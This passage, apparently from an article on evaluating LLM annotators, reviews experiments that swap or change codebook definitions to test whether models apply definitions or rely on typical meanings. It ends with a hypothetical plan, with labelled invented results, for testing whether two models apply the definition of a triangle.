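Reversing the order of the entries in the fullest codebook changed 21.2% of the predictions on a subset of 312 examples. Accuracy was almost the same in both orders, at 61.9% and 62.5%, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the instability. With swapped names, F1 ranged from 0.064 to 0.191, depending on the prompting method.

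He and colleagues caution that their prompts still contained some of the original names, so the models had conflicting instructions. The low scores also do not show which wrong answers the models gave. They therefore do not prove that models ignore definitions and rely on what a word usually brings to mind.

Mishra and colleagues reassigned the definitions of three political datasets in ten different ways and gave them to Mistral-7B, with 1,000 documents per dataset. They then separated the model's answers by type. The table shows the average percentage of each type.

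| Dataset | Matches the reassigned definition | Matches the original label | Another valid label | Not a valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Party manifestos | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

The model rarely followed the new definitions. A random choice among the protest codebook's eight categories would match 12.5% of the time. But only the second column of figures suggests that the model kept to the familiar meaning. In two of the three datasets, most answers matched neither the old label nor the new definition, which looks more like confusion. The model could do better when the instructions agreed with each other. In a related experiment that swapped the definitions of "assassination" and "terrorism", the score on the new labels rose from 0.370 to 0.739 after the researchers relabelled the worked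 examples to match.

An answer that matches the original label does not show that the model relies on a prototype, because the model might be ignoring the new definition of "protest" and applying the usual one. The swap tests also used human labels, translated into the new names, so any errors in those labels affect the figures. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing each answer with the one the model gave before the swap.

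The audit also shows why higher scores may not mean better use of a definition. Training on human-labelled examples raised the models' scores under the original codebooks in every case. But when the definitions changed, the trained models kept to the original labels 5 to 29 percentage points more often, and training did not reliably make them follow the new definitions.

Newer models have done better on a more natural version of the test. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 with competing definitions that researchers use. It compared the share of answers that changed under a different definition with the share that changed when a definition was only reworded. For protests, a different definition changed 39.5% of Gemma's answers on average, and a rewording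 changed 5.6%. Different definitions changed more answers than rewordings did for all six concepts and all three models.

The models' answers mostly changed in the direction the definitions required. When a stricter edition of a protest codebook left out labour strikes, Gemma moved 264 reports from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 the other way. Another comparison used two definitions of assassination that differed only in whether the victim had to die. Of the reports a model accepted under the stricter definition, between 90.4% and 95.5% were also accepted under the looser one. The figure should be 100%, though some of Claude's shortfall may be chance, because it also changed about 12% of its answers on assassination when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

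An evaluator has to check which answers changed as well as how many, because a large change is not always a good sign. Claude changed 61% of its answers about fake news, but it was giving whole batches of claims the same label. The claims were single sentences that often lacked the facts the definitions required.

A model that only becomes more cautious about applying a label when it reads a stricter definition would also change its answers in the right direction. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) found that models flagged fewer messages as toxic under narrow definitions and more under broad ones. The models may have applied the conditions in each definition, or they may only have shifted their general cut-off. Unclear wording also causes errors. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement both among people and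 between people and models.

Changing the definition a model is given can also point to faulty labels. Casanova and colleagues gave models each dataset's own definition and definitions borrowed from other datasets. With one borrowed definition of hate speech, the models matched the labels slightly better than with the datasets' own definitions (82.6% versus 82.0%). They suggest that the labels may not follow the stated definitions, or that the borrowed wording suits the models better. A gap of 0.6 points is weak evidence, but a large gap would be a good reason to examine the labels.

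The same study found that definitions and examples corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors, and 20.8% of those made with very high confidence. Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct answers to items with wrong gold labels.

### A plan for one concept

Suppose model A scores 86% and model B scores 94% on a 1,000-image test meant to measure how well models apply the geometric definition of a triangle. The models disagree on 200 images. To find out whether B applies the definition better, the evaluator starts with checks that need no human labels.

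The evaluator first writes down how to label doubtful cases: a shape with rounded corners or gaps is not a triangle. A program then draws 200 shapes: 50 ordinary triangles on a flat base, 50 thin triangles with no horizontal side, 50 triangles with one tip sliced off, and 50 other shapes, such as squares. A model that judged every shape by its resemblance to a typical triangle would mislabel the thin and sliced ones and score 50%.

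Both models then classify the same shapes with the added condition that a figure counts only if none of its sides is horizontal. The 50 ordinary triangles should now fail, even though they are the most typical, and no other answer should change. A reworded version of the original definition serves as a control.

If these checks favour A, the evaluator takes a random 50 of the 200 disagreements. Five people answer the three attribute questions about each image, without seeing the gold labels or the models' answers, and a majority settles each question. Ten other people rate how typical each image is. The two artificial test-takers can then take this part of the test, since the attribute answers give the definition program the facts it needs. The results might look like this:

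| Check | Human answers needed | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes drawn by the program | 0 | A gets 196 of 200 right, B gets 104 |
| Added condition | 0 | Of the 50 answers that should change, A changes 47 and B changes 6 |
| Reworded definition | 0 | A changes 2 of 200 answers, B changes 3 |
| Attribute questions on 50 disagreements | 750 | The derived label contradicts the gold label on 36 |
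| Typicality ratings of the same 50 | 500 | The typicality scorer matches 35 gold labels, the definition program 14 |

With 36 wrong labels out of 50, the share of wrong labels among all the disagreements is probably between 58% and 83%. That range is above one half, so the gold labels very likely rank the two models in the wrong order. The last row of the table indicates that typicality is the reason. The check takes 1,250 short answers from people, whereas asking the attribute questions about every image would take 15,000.

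To confirm the new ranking, the evaluator can ask the same questions about the remaining 150 disagreements, which takes another 2,250 answers, and rescore both models. If the derived labels had agreed with most of the gold labels, A's low score would stand. Something else, such as difficulty with photographs or untidy drawings, would then have to explain why A did well on the drawn shapes but poorly on the benchmark.
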